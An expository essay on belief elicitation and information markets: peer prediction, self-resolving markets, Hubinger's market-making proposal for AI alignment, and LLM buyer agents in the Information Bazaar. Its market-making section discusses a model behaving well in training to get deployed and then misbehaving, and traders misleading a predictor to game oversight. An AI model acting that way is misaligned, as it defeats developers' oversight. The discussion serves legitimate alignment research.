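The main theorem is that honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough. The participants must be risk-neutral and perfectly rational, know this about one another, and share a prior. Each different observation must lead to a different belief, and nobody's information can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive. Their observations must also be independent given the true answer, which they would not be if half the participants had read the same newspaper story.

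The required k depends heavily on how much each person knows. Suppose participants bet on whether a reply is the kind that 80% of raters accept or the kind that 30% accept, and each has only her own reaction to go on. The theorem's formula then gives a k of 12. If the acceptance rates were 60% and 50%, it would give 295. A developer who wants to avoid the cost of a panel could end up paying flat fees to hundreds of people, although the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, and a smaller one might do in practice.

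Uninformative forecasting is still an equilibrium here, but it pays badly. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody after the first participant improves on the previous forecast, so later scored participants earn nothing. This result depends on settling every bet by the single final forecast. If the developer instead settled each bet by the forecast made a fixed, even number of places later, participants could alternate between 0 and 1 and, in theory, collect infinite payments.

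Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and describe empirical tests as the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers paid them according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's predictions were correct for 75% of the replications. However, the traders had thought they were in an ordinary prediction market, so their accuracy is no evidence that people would bet as carefully if they knew that prices alone would determine their pay.

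### Claims that nobody can confirm or refute

Some claims are about observable facts, but no observation could settle them. One example is "there is a wording of the notice that will never make a user complain". Confirming it would mean waiting for every future user, and refuting it would mean trying every possible wording. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) shows how people could bet on such claims by playing a game.

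The buyer of a contract names a wording, and her opponent names a user likely to complain about it. The developer checks that one user, and the buyer wins $1 if the user did not complain. In the full version, each player may name a finite list of wordings or users instead of just one. The price of the claim is what people will pay to take the buyer's side. Claims with more layers of "there is" and "for every" take more turns.

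They prove that in a market of competing computer programs, the price of every claim eventually converges. It converges to $1 if some program can play the buyer's side and beat every opposing program. But a claim can be true even though no program can find the buyer's winning moves, and in that case the theorem doesn't establish where the price will end up. They also show that no design can close this gap completely. Once the market includes all claims with four such layers, no computable rule can make every contract's value approach 1 if its claim is true and 0 if it is false.

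Every game still ends with a fact that somebody can look up, and "the assistant should have told her family" doesn't obviously lead to one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave such "subjective" sentences to future work, but they suggest a way to think about them. "Bob committed the crime" may never be confirmed directly, yet it is useful because it goes together with claims people can check, such as that office supplies will go missing if you hire him. On this view, "it was wrong to tell her family" would summarise a cluster of predictions, such as that she will feel betrayed and that other users will confide less. Someone who thinks breaking a confidence is wrong even if nobody ever finds out would say this summary leaves out the main point.

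### Raters with different values

In peer prediction and the truth serum, the common-prior assumption requires raters to agree about how common each opinion is and what one person's opinion reveals about another's. They don't have to share any values, so the assumption is less demanding for moral questions than it seems. Two people who disagree about confidentiality could still agree that 60% of raters accept a particular kind of reply. Miller and colleagues expect most raters to trust the estimates of a developer with a long record of past ratings, but no developer has such a record for a kind of behaviour that no assistant has shown before.

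Even with a good record, a rater may know that she is unusual. For example, a rater whose brother was violent might find the reply unacceptable but believe that the other rater will accept it with probability 0.65. If she is honest, the developer scores her on a forecast of 0.45, and she expects a score of 0.7325. If she lies, the developer uses 0.7, which is closer to what she believes, and she expects 0.77. Anyone who puts the other rater's chance of accepting above 0.575, the midpoint between the two forecasts, expects a higher score for saying "acceptable", whatever she thinks of the reply. The payment encourages her to conceal an opinion that the developer badly needs to hear. The truth serum can have a similar problem because it relies on respondents treating their own opinions as a sign of what others think, and she has good reason not to treat hers that way.

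Miller and colleagues suggest estimating separate probabilities for groups of raters with different tastes, and letting raters state any unusual beliefs before they see the case. Either could help here, but the developer would have to know about the violent brother or give the rater a way to report what she learned from him. A rater may also know how her peer thinks, as when an economist on a grant panel can guess what the computer scientists will like. Miller and colleagues advise asking about each aspect separately, so that nothing a rater leaves out would help predict her peer's answers. A developer might ask whether the reply protected the user and, separately, whether it honoured her trust.

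The self-resolving market is harder to rescue, because its theorem assumes a true answer that accounts for everything the participants' opinions have in common. People who grew up with violent relatives may lean the opposite way on confidentiality from people who lost a friend to suicide, even if they all agree on the facts of the case. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about the probability of an event, but his theorem gives no reason to expect people who want different things to converge. If the participants disagree in this way, each has to forecast the opinion of whoever comes last, so the price depends on who is likely to turn up, even if everyone is honest.

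## Can a market predict what a person would think after hearing every argument?

A developer can choose in advance the person whose view the market should forecast, so that the price doesn't depend on whoever happens to forecast last. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) turns this idea into a way of training language models. The aim is to forecast what the person would think after seeing all the relevant information, even though she will never have time to read most of it.

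The method involves a human judge, who could be a member of the panel from earlier, and two models. The predictor forecasts the judge's final view, and the trader writes arguments for her to read. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant should message the user's brother, training goes like this:

1. The predictor gives a probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. The trader writes the argument that will change this prediction the most, in either direction.
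3. The predictor takes the argument into account and gives a new probability. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions settle down or the rounds run out.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives her own probability.

The developer rewards the predictor at every step for coming close to the judge's final answer, and rewards the trader for the size of the change each argument causes.

Suppose the predictor starts at 0.50. The trader points out that the notice would be two lines long and contain nothing from the chat, and the prediction rises to 0.70. The trader then points out that the user mentioned earlier in the conversation that she had asked her brother to give back his key. The prediction falls to 0.20, and further arguments barely change it. The judge reads both points and says 0.15. Since the developer compares even the opening prediction with 0.15, the predictor should learn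 to start much lower in similar cases, before anyone mentions the key.

After training, the developer discards the trader and uses only the predictor. As in Christiano's virtual moderation, a model replaces a slow human judgement, but here it predicts what the judge would decide after hearing the most persuasive arguments the trader could find.

### What a stable price tells the developer

Hubinger got the idea by imagining a bettor who can tamper with the event she is betting on. A contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs p, and one that pays $1 if the answer is no costs 1 − p. The bettor has a stake s, too small to move the price, and can change the probability of yes from p to q.

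If q is higher than p, she buys s/p yes contracts. Each is now worth q on average, so her expected profit is

s·q/p − s = s(q − p)/p.

If q is lower, she buys s/(1 − p) no contracts, each worth 1 − q on average, and her expected profit is

s(1 − q)/(1 − p) − s = s(p − q)/(1 − p).

At a price of 0.6, an action that raises the probability to 0.9 earns her 0.5s, while one that lowers it to 0.3 earns her 0.75s. Lowering it earns more because a "no" contract costs 0.4 and a "yes" contract costs 0.6, so her stake buys more "no" contracts. Lowering the probability only to 0.4 would earn her as much as raising it to 0.9.

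If many such people are looking for a profit and the price still doesn't move, the price must already reflect everything they could do, including things nobody has done yet. In Hubinger's method, the event is the judge finally answering yes, and the ways of tampering with it are arguments. A stable price is then a forecast of what she would think after hearing every argument that could sway her. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for a set of views that further reflection would not change.

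Predicting what a person would think after hearing every argument goes further than the extrapolated volition of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, which adds to her knowledge but keeps her values fixed. Arguments can change her values too. If the trader finds a story that makes the judge ashamed of caring so much about secrecy, the predictor will learn to forecast her new view, whether or not her old one rested on a mistake. A commenter on Hubinger's post also warned that a judge who has stopped changing her mind may still be wrong.

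### Paying a liar for each change of mind

Hubinger's method resembles an older proposal, Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines a buyer with a yes-or-no question and a seller who has a lot of evidence about it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but not that she has seen all of it, so the seller can probably make a case for either answer.

In Grace's solution, the buyer pays the seller each time she changes her mind within a set period. If the seller stops when his remaining evidence would change her mind again, he gives up a payment. So he earns the most by leaving her with the answer that all the evidence supports, even if he never shows her all of it.

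The buyer could cheat by reading the evidence and refusing to admit that it changed her mind. To prevent this, Grace would have her commit to act on whatever official view she holds when the period ends. For example, a company choosing a privacy rule could promise to adopt whichever rule it officially favours on the last day. If the buyer has no action to take, she could commit to a bet instead.

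Grace thinks the scheme seems to work even for questions about what one ought to do, and that the seller needn't understand or share the buyer's values. That would help a developer, who could hire experts on family violence without first asking their views on confidentiality. But the scheme relies on evidence that the buyer can verify. She can check a statistic about relatives who received a notice, but an appeal to loyalty may change her mind without giving her anything to check.

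Paying for changes of mind also gives a seller who plans ahead a reason to split his information into ever smaller pieces. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually concluded that this made the scheme untenable. Suppose the buyer puts the probability that telling the family is right at 0.49, and the seller has ten facts in favour and ten against, each of which moves her probability by 0.03. If he shows her everything at once, she ends up where she started and he earns nothing. If he shows her the ten favourable facts together and then the ten unfavourable ones, she changes her mind twice. If he alternates between them one at a time, she changes it twenty times and still ends up at 0.49, which earns him $200 at $10 a change.

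Hubinger's trader is rewarded for how far the prediction moves, so splitting a move into smaller ones no longer earns more. Twenty moves of 0.03 earn 0.6, the same as two moves of 0.3. But a trader that plans ahead can still gain by misleading the predictor first, as in an ordinary prediction market. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, a decisive fact would raise it to 0.9, and a one-sided anecdote would lower it to 0.5. The trader earns 0.3 if it starts with the fact, because the anecdote then has no effect, but 0.5 if it starts with the anecdote (0.1 for the fall to 0.5, then 0.4 for the rise to 0.9).

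Hubinger's answer is that the trader must be myopic. A myopic trader compares 0.3 with 0.1 and starts with the decisive fact. (If the anecdote could lower the prediction to 0.2, even a myopic trader would start there, but it would then produce the fact in the next round.)

Hubinger counts the need for myopia as an advantage, since he thinks almost every approach to training needs some form of it. In debate, for example, a model that plans beyond the current debate might behave well during training so that it gets deployed, and then misbehave. To rule this out, the developer has to show that the model's planning stops at the end of each debate. In market making, she only has to show that the model doesn't plan several steps ahead, which Hubinger expects to be easier. He suggests using the predictor to help check both the trader and itself, along with tools for inspecting the models' internals.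 In the comments, he acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work.

### Evidence that is worth more together

Whether traders profit by waiting also depends on how one piece of evidence changes the value of another. Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2016) studies this in prediction markets where each trader has some private information and can trade more than once. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once traders know the other, and complements if each is worth more. Chen and Waggoner show that in equilibrium traders reveal substitutes as early as they can and hold back complements for as long as they can.

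As an example of substitutes, suppose two traders have read the same follow-up study, which justifies the move from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example. Whoever trades first expects to earn all 19.3 points and the other earns nothing, so both hurry to trade.

Now suppose the user has two brothers. One trader knows which brother would receive the notice, and another knows which brother is violent. Either fact alone leaves the price at 0.5, but together they almost settle the question. The trader who publishes her fact first earns nothing, and the other can then move the price close to 0 or 1 and earn nearly 69.3 points, so each would rather wait for the other to publish.

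In Hubinger's method, a single trader has all the evidence, so no rival can trade on it first. A trader that plans ahead therefore has no reason to hurry, even when pieces of evidence are substitutes. The trader reveals them promptly only if it is myopic.

Myopia can cause its own problems when facts are complements. A myopic trader has no reason to mention which brother would get the notice unless it can also say in the same argument which one is violent. Two facts fit easily into one argument. But if a case depends on fifty facts, and none changes anything until the judge has most of the others, a myopic trader may never start presenting it. The predictions would then look stable because no single argument would move them, even though a long series would.

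### The comparison with debate

In AI safety via debate, an older proposal, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes market making as a variant of debate. Hubinger argues that market making should come closer to a person's reflective equilibrium, because debate gives the judge only the best arguments for the two most convincing positions, while the trader can use any argument that would change the person's view.

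He also borrows cross-examination from debate as a defence against lies. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader saved when it wrote the argument. In the next round, the trader can question this copy or inspect its internal workings, and it earns a reward if it exposes a lie and the prediction moves back. If the predictor accounts for this exposure in advance, its prediction will hardly move in response to the lie, so lying stops being profitable. This works only for lies that questioning or inspection can catch.

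A commenter objected that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose she has to find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can only check the addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, one model claims a total and says what each half of the list adds up to. If the total is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and the other model can point to the half that contains the error. They keep halving the list this way, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, she has no reason to believe what the trader says about half the list, so she would have to check all 1,023 additions.

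The commenter put this in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Market making would correspond to NP, the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Debate would correspond to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

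Hubinger replied that the judge might need only one argument if the trader may quote the predictor's answers to other questions. Suppose the judge must add 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the predictor wrongly forecasts that the judge will say 16. The trader can argue that the predictor gives 8 for the first two numbers and 9 for the last two, and the judge can check that 8 + 9 = 17.

He proves by induction that a predictor that leaves the trader no chance of profit must be right about lists of any length. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument, one that states the sum of a one-number list and one that adds up the predictor's answers for the two halves of a longer list. If the predictor is wrong about a one-number list, the trader can profit by correcting it. If the predictor is right about every list shorter than n, the trader can profit by correcting any error about a list of length n, quoting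 the predictor's answers for the two halves.

The commenter answered that this makes the judge trust answers she cannot check, at a stage of training when many of them are still wrong. The answers can also support each other in a circle. For example, the trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing its claim that 8 − 5 = 2. The sums avoid this only because each claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers.

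Another reply in the discussion suggested that a judge who knows the predictor is more reliable on simpler questions will find arguments from simpler cases more convincing, so correct answers will gradually spread from easy questions to hard ones. The reply conceded that this is much less natural when it isn't obvious which cases are simpler. Questions about confidentiality have this problem. A judge might defend telling the brother by saying that users would want it, and defend the claim about users by saying that telling him is right. Neither claim is clearly simpler, and someone who already believes both may not notice that the reasoning is circular.

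Debate can have circular arguments too, but the debaters show the judge a whole line of reasoning, so an opponent can point out a short circle. One proposal in the comments would also deduct part of a debater's score each time they ask to go deeper into a disputed claim, so a debater who keeps asking and never reaches anything the judge can check would lose.

In the commenter's other example, the predictor and the trader can see every coin in a set of tossed coins, but the judge sees only the coins that the trader reveals. She estimates the number of heads by counting the heads she has seen and adding half the number of coins she hasn't seen. Suppose 620 of 1,000 coins are heads, and there is time for the trader to reveal only ten, picked at random. Her estimate starts at 500 and each revealed coin raises or lowers it by 0.5, so on average it ends at about 501. A predictor rewarded for matching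 her final answer should therefore predict about 501, although it can see 620 heads.

The trader earns about 0.5 at every step by revealing random coins to a predictor that has adapted to this strategy. It would earn nothing if the predictor announced 620 at the start and never changed its prediction. The commenter therefore doubted that training would settle on the truth.

Hubinger objected that this trader isn't myopic in his sense, because it gains only by accounting for how its own habits have shaped the predictor. A myopic trader would treat the predictor as given and look for the best argument against it. The commenter asked how to train such a trader. Hubinger answered that common training methods at least don't discourage this kind of myopia, but guaranteeing it would require an extra constraint, such as the checks he proposes in the post.

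The commenter accepted that market making could solve any computable problem if the judge trusts the predictor's quoted answers and this trust doesn't cause training to break down, but thought it uncertain whether those conditions would hold. Hubinger's follow-up, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), places market making in a higher complexity class than plain debate. His proofs give lower bounds, so a proposal could be stronger than its place suggests. They also assume that models play optimally, so they don't resolve the commenter's doubts about what training would produce. According to a later note, his list of proposals is out of date.

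### An experiment with language models

Hubinger thought that experiments would be highly valuable. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of market making on sixteen language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each run, the same model acted as both predictor and trader. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence supporting or attacking the claim, and was told to shift the probability as far as possible without making anything up. The predictor then answered again.

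A run ends after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other. This is a loose definition of stability, because 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would count as stable even though they fall on both sides of 0.5. Gho and colleagues compare the accuracy of the first and last answers on five sets of questions. The table shows the average change for each family in percentage points.

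| Test | What it covers | Qwen | GPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +6.08 | +2.74 | +5.00 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Everyday reasoning | +6.67 | +0.99 | +0.89 |
| Scruples | Dilemmas from online advice forums | +6.05 | +1.19 | +1.14 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | Basic moral intuitions | +6.05 | +1.77 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS Justice | Fairness and impartiality | +9.99 | −0.31 | −0.86 |

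(The paper prints an average of −1.00 for GPT on ETHICS Justice, but its five individual results average −0.31.)

Individual results vary a lot around these averages, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Qwen's large gain on ETHICS Justice comes mainly from three mid-sized models that improved by 18 to 20 points, while the largest Qwen model improved by only 0.44. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because small ones cannot handle the exchange and large ones have less room to improve. Some results don't fit this pattern, such as the largest Qwen model's 13-point gain on Scruples, the highest of any model on that test. The paper gives no error bars, so many of the changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

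Even the large gains are hard to attribute to market making. The model has several more chances to think about the question before its last answer, and it might have improved just as much if the developer had simply asked it to reconsider. A comparison with that simpler procedure would have helped separate the two explanations. Gho and colleagues also say that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no table for this, and they mention that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

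The experiment also leaves out the human judge. Hubinger's predictor learns to forecast what a person will think after reading the arguments. The models in this experiment receive no training during it, and they answer questions with fixed labels. One example asks whether it was morally wrong for the speaker to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. Learning to give the accepted answer to such a question is very different from forecasting how one person would weigh her brother's help against her privacy. If she disagreed with the label after careful thought, a correct forecast of her view would count as an error.

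A more direct test would be to ask people for their views, have them read the trader's arguments, and check whether the predictor had correctly forecast their views afterwards. Some of them could read a different trader's arguments instead. If people who started with similar views finished with very different ones depending on whose arguments they read, the predictor would be forecasting the effect of a particular set of arguments rather than a settled view that people would reach after any thorough discussion.

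Gho and colleagues assume that the trader argues in good faith and leave deceptive traders to future work. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery published a benchmark in 2025 that is better suited to that problem. It measures how much more an AI earns under an oversight mechanism by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, and they demonstrate it on debate.

The earlier betting example shows why market making needs such a test. Suppose the true answer is yes and the price is 0.6. If an honest argument would raise the price to 0.9 and a misleading one would lower it to 0.3, honesty earns 0.5s and deception earns 0.75s. Honesty earns more only if the predictor anticipates the rebuttal well enough to keep the price above 0.4 after receiving the misleading argument.

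Measuring this difference requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answer in the case of the user and her brother. A developer could instead use cases that a panel has already studied at length, and check whether the trader earns more by arguing for the panel's verdict than by arguing against it.

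## Can a language model judge information before its owner pays for it?

In Hubinger's method, the judge reads every argument for free, because the developer owns the model that writes them. Outside experts can't afford to give their work away. Suppose a researcher has spent months reviewing what happens after relatives receive a warning, and offers to sell her review to the company that writes the assistant's privacy rules. The company wants to read the review before paying, but once it has, it has no need to pay.

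Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox and credit it to Kenneth Arrow. Bergemann and Ottaviani note in *Information markets and nonmarkets* that a seller can pretend to have better information than she has, so the buyer has good reason to want to look first. The law only partly protects an honest seller. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that a patent requires the owner to publish the idea, and that enforcing a confidentiality agreement takes monitoring and lawsuits.

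### The value of a review before and after reading

Suppose telling the family scores 100 points if notices usually help and 0 if they usually do harm, and keeping quiet scores 50 either way. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that notices usually help, so it expects 40 points from telling and keeps quiet. The review reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time.

| The review concludes that notices | Chance of this conclusion | Expected score if the company tells | Better rule | Gain over keeping quiet |
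|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.44 | 72.7 | Tell | 22.7 |
| Do harm | 0.56 | 14.3 | Keep quiet | 0 |

Let U(x) be the score from choice x, let x₀ be the company's choice without the review, and let p be the price. The ex post value of a review that concludes i, meaning its value once the company has read it, is

maxₓ E[U(x) | i] − E[U(x₀) | i] − p.

The ex ante value, before reading, is the average of this over every conclusion the review might reach:

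Σᵢ P(i) · maxₓ E[U(x) | i] − maxₓ E[U(x)] − p.

At a price of 6 points, the ex post value is 16.7 if the review favours telling and −6 if it doesn't. The ex ante value is 0.44 × 16.7 − 0.56 × 6 = 4.0.

If the company could read first and pay only for a review that changes its rule, it would expect 7.4 points instead of 4. The researcher would earn only 2.6 on average, so she would raise her price. At 13.6 points, both sides would expect exactly what they expected from a blind sale at 6. (She would also earn nothing for an honest finding that the current rule is right, which gives her a reason to prefer findings that upset it.)

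Reading first is more useful when the company doesn't know which reviews are good. If half the reviews on offer are padding, a company that buys without reading will pay at most 5 points. Honest authors who have to charge 6 to cover their costs will leave the market, and the company has no reason to pay for the padding that remains. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970 with the example of used cars. If the company could recognise padding by reading it first, honest authors could stay.

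### The Information Bazaar

A person can't choose to forget what she has read. A language model can read a text in one session and, if nobody saves the session or trains the model on it, retain nothing. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market around this ability and called it the Information Bazaar. (The conference version has a different title and order of authors: *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024).)

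In the Bazaar, the company would give its question and a budget to a buyer agent, a program that runs on a language model. The agent posts a tender, a public request for information. Vendors' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes, each containing the full text of a passage and its price. The buyer agent narrows these down to three, and the language model reads them and decides which to buy. The agent pays the quoted price for those passages and deletes the rest.

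The agent can then ask follow-up questions. After buying a passage on how relatives respond to notices, it might post a new tender to find out how often the relative is the source of the danger. The follow-up answers improve the answer to the original question, but the agent asks for them only after a purchase, so they don't help it judge whether a quote is worth buying.

Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. They had Llama 2 write questions that could each be answered by a particular passage, called the gold passage, and kept the best 110. To measure the effect of inspection, they offered three models the gold passage and two other relevant passages, sometimes showing the full text and sometimes only the titles of the paper and section. The table shows how inspection changed the models' purchases, in percentage points.

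| What the model bought | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +18.34 | +17.24 | +4.79 |
| The gold passage and others | −13.06 | +1.38 | +3.83 |
| Only other passages | −6.65 | −14.75 | −3.45 |
| Nothing | +3.63 | −6.90 | −6.71 |

All three models bought the gold passage alone more often when they could read it. The four rows seem to cover every possible purchase, so each model's column should add up to zero. The columns are off by 1.5 to 3 points, which is a reason to doubt the decimals, but the gains for Llama 2 and GPT-4 are much larger than that.

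The models were less reliable about price. When Rahaman and colleagues offered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two rewordings of the same passage at different prices, the models often failed to buy only the cheaper one. They did better when the prompt had them write an argument between two characters, one who wanted the best information and one who watched the budget. Llama 2 also tended to avoid very cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

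The order of the options also affected the models' choices. In a test of only ten questions, Llama 2 favoured the last of three passages, GPT-3.5 avoided the first, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last.

Answers improved as the budget rose from $10 to $200 in the market's play money, and for the same spending they were generally better with inspection. Without inspection, quality stopped improving after about $50. Llama 2 was the buyer, and GPT-4 evaluated the answers. Two people who checked 50 of GPT-4's verdicts agreed with it about as often as with each other. However, GPT-4 had a reference answer to compare with, which the paper says could come from asking GPT-4 the question. An answer could therefore win by resembling what GPT-4 would have said without any purchased information.

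Vendors in the simulation couldn't change their prices, which depended on how often other researchers had cited the paper's first author. The experiment therefore shows how models choose among fixed offers, but not what vendors would charge once they learned what buyers would pay.

The paper's theorem about the benefit of inspection assumes that reading a text never makes it less desirable. That is false in the example above, where a review that supports the current rule turns out to be worth nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the theorem is incorrectly formulated and prove a corrected version. A buyer who updates her beliefs correctly can expect information to leave her decision at least as good, before costs, because she can still make her original choice whatever she reads. If inspection is free, she will always want more of it.

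### Do newer models make better buyers?

The models in the Bazaar are now several generations old. In most later experiments, models buy ordinary products, which tests only some of the abilities a model needs in the Bazaar. But these experiments clearly show that models newer than those of 2023 are still biased towards certain positions.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose from eight products in two rows of four. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The paper estimates that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4%. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, and strong position effects remained when the models received a plain text list. When Google replaced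 a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

These models also missed small advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. This suggests that a model in an information market could pass over a slightly better review for one that appears higher on the list.

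A vendor can also influence a model through wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Sentences that had similar effects at equal prices differed in how much of a price increase they could offset. In six of the tests, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the sentence's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

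Buecheler and colleagues alternated the order of the products, which stops a preference for the first option from inflating the results. Alternating can also hide that preference, because a model that always picks the first product will choose each one half the time and appear to have no preference. A platform that shuffled its quotes would treat vendors more fairly, but an agent with this bias would still be choosing at random. To detect the bias, the platform would need to show the agent the same quotes in several orders and check whether its choice stayed the same.

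If vendors could set their own prices, the agent would also have to bargain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models, in which the buyer had more information about demand than the seller. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. The delay lost them 21–34% of the available gains, depending on how patient they were. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Claude tried 13 times to accept an offer that would lose it money, although it had its own valuation of the item. A safeguard outside the model blocked every attempt. A spending limit would give the Bazaar similar protection against overpaying, but wouldn't stop an agent from buying a useless passage within budget.

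Repeating the Bazaar experiment with a current model might be misleading, because the model may have seen those 2023 papers in training. A fair test would use documents written after the model's training ended. *Paying to Know* (2026), which proposes a market in product information, lists a model's existing knowledge as an open problem for buyer agents in general. An agent should pay for a fact only if it can't settle the question from what it already knows, so it has to judge its own knowledge accurately.

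### Making the model forget

Inspection solves Arrow's problem only if the agent keeps nothing it doesn't buy. A company that runs the agent on its own computers could save every text it was offered, buy none of them and read them later for free. Vendors would expect this and stop sending full texts. The company is therefore better off if it can't save texts it hasn't bought.

In the simulation, the Bazaar controls the buyer agents and erases rejected quotes itself. A real platform would have to convince vendors that it does the same. Schlegel and Sun analyse the problem as a game in which a player can take an imaginary drug that erases chosen memories. In their version of the sale, the buyer pays before reading. If he doesn't like the information, he gets his money back only after taking the drug to forget it. With suitable payoffs, this allows a sale that would otherwise fail.

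For AI agents, the paper suggests replacing the drug with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending any texts, vendors can check cryptographically which program is running inside, and so confirm that it deletes the texts it rejects. The paper cites a slowdown of no more than 7% for language models on one type of chip. But researchers have broken into such environments, for example by timing how the chip uses its memory, so a vendor with a very valuable secret might still refuse to send it.

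Even perfect deletion leaves a small leak, because the decision to buy can itself hint at what a text says.

### Cheap copies

Forgetting protects the texts that the buyer rejects. The ones she buys are still easy to copy, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count this as a separate flaw of information markets. Suppose the review costs 60 points to write, and the researcher expects ten companies to pay 6 each. If the first company passes it on to the other nine, the researcher can't recover her costs, since the first company would have paid at most 10. If she expects this, she won't write the review.

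Good buyer agents could make this worse. The Bazaar allows several vendors to own and price the same passage, and a sensible agent buys the cheapest version. A vendor who bought the review for 6 points, reworded it and offered it for 1 would take the researcher's remaining customers. The experiment's fixed prices prevented this undercutting, so its results can't show how serious the problem would be.

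Bergemann and Ottaviani explain why no solution is fully satisfactory. Once the review exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so everyone else is best off if it is free. But if authors expect that, they have no financial reason to write. A sealed program could use the review for a single decision and then delete it, which fits Schlegel and Sun's proposals for information that can be used only once. The company would then receive a recommended rule without the evidence behind it and have trouble explaining the rule to a user whose family had just received a notice.

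### Questions that no passage answers

Rahaman and colleagues did not test any questions about values. They wrote each question from a passage that answers it, and one example is about the difference between two types of language model. A vendor could sell similar passages about what relatives do after a notice. Some relevant facts, such as what the user's brother is like, may not be in any document, though Rahaman and colleagues suggest that language models could interview people to collect unwritten knowledge.

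But the company can't learn from any passage how much the user's trust matters compared with her safety. In the example, the scores of 100, 50 and 0 already include that judgement. If the company valued confidentiality more and gave keeping quiet a score of 75, telling would no longer be the better rule even after a favourable review, because telling would have an expected score of only 72.7. The review would then be worth nothing. An agent therefore can't price the evidence until someone has told it what the outcomes are worth.

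If nobody tells the agent what its buyer prefers, it may use preferences of its own. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models travel choices with no objectively correct answer. The models' choices generally implied that they would pay more for extras than people do, and changing the prompt changed the amounts.

The agent could also ask its user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate how much a user's answer would improve their decision, and ask only if the improvement outweighed the effort of answering. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. An agent that buys evidence about family notices could use the same method to decide whether to ask its user how she weighs privacy against safety.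 Her answer would reflect her present preference, though, which might change once she read the evidence the agent had bought.

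## Why is one inspection not enough, and does recursion repair it?

Reading an offer in full before buying it doesn't protect an agent from facts the seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with an example whose numbers fit the company that writes the assistant's privacy rules.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 0.1 probability that telling families leaves users worse off. A seller offers the result of a trial in which patients did worse after a clinic informed their relatives. The company's agent reads the offer and raises the probability to 0.4. But the seller also knows that the clinic sent relatives the patients' full records, while the company would send only two lines. If she had included this, the agent would have raised the probability only to 0.2.

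The seller hasn't lied and the agent hasn't miscalculated. Suppose a third of such trials sent the full record and the rest sent a short notice. The right probability is 0.2 after a full-record trial and 0.5 after a short-notice one. An agent that can't tell which kind it is reading about should settle on ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.4.

The example scores the company's forecast with the logarithmic rule. If telling families does turn out to leave users worse off, the bare result improves the company's score by ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and the full account improves it by only ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The paper compares these two figures, but nobody knows the true answer at the time of the sale. What the agent would pay depends on the expected gain, which for a move from p to q is

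q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

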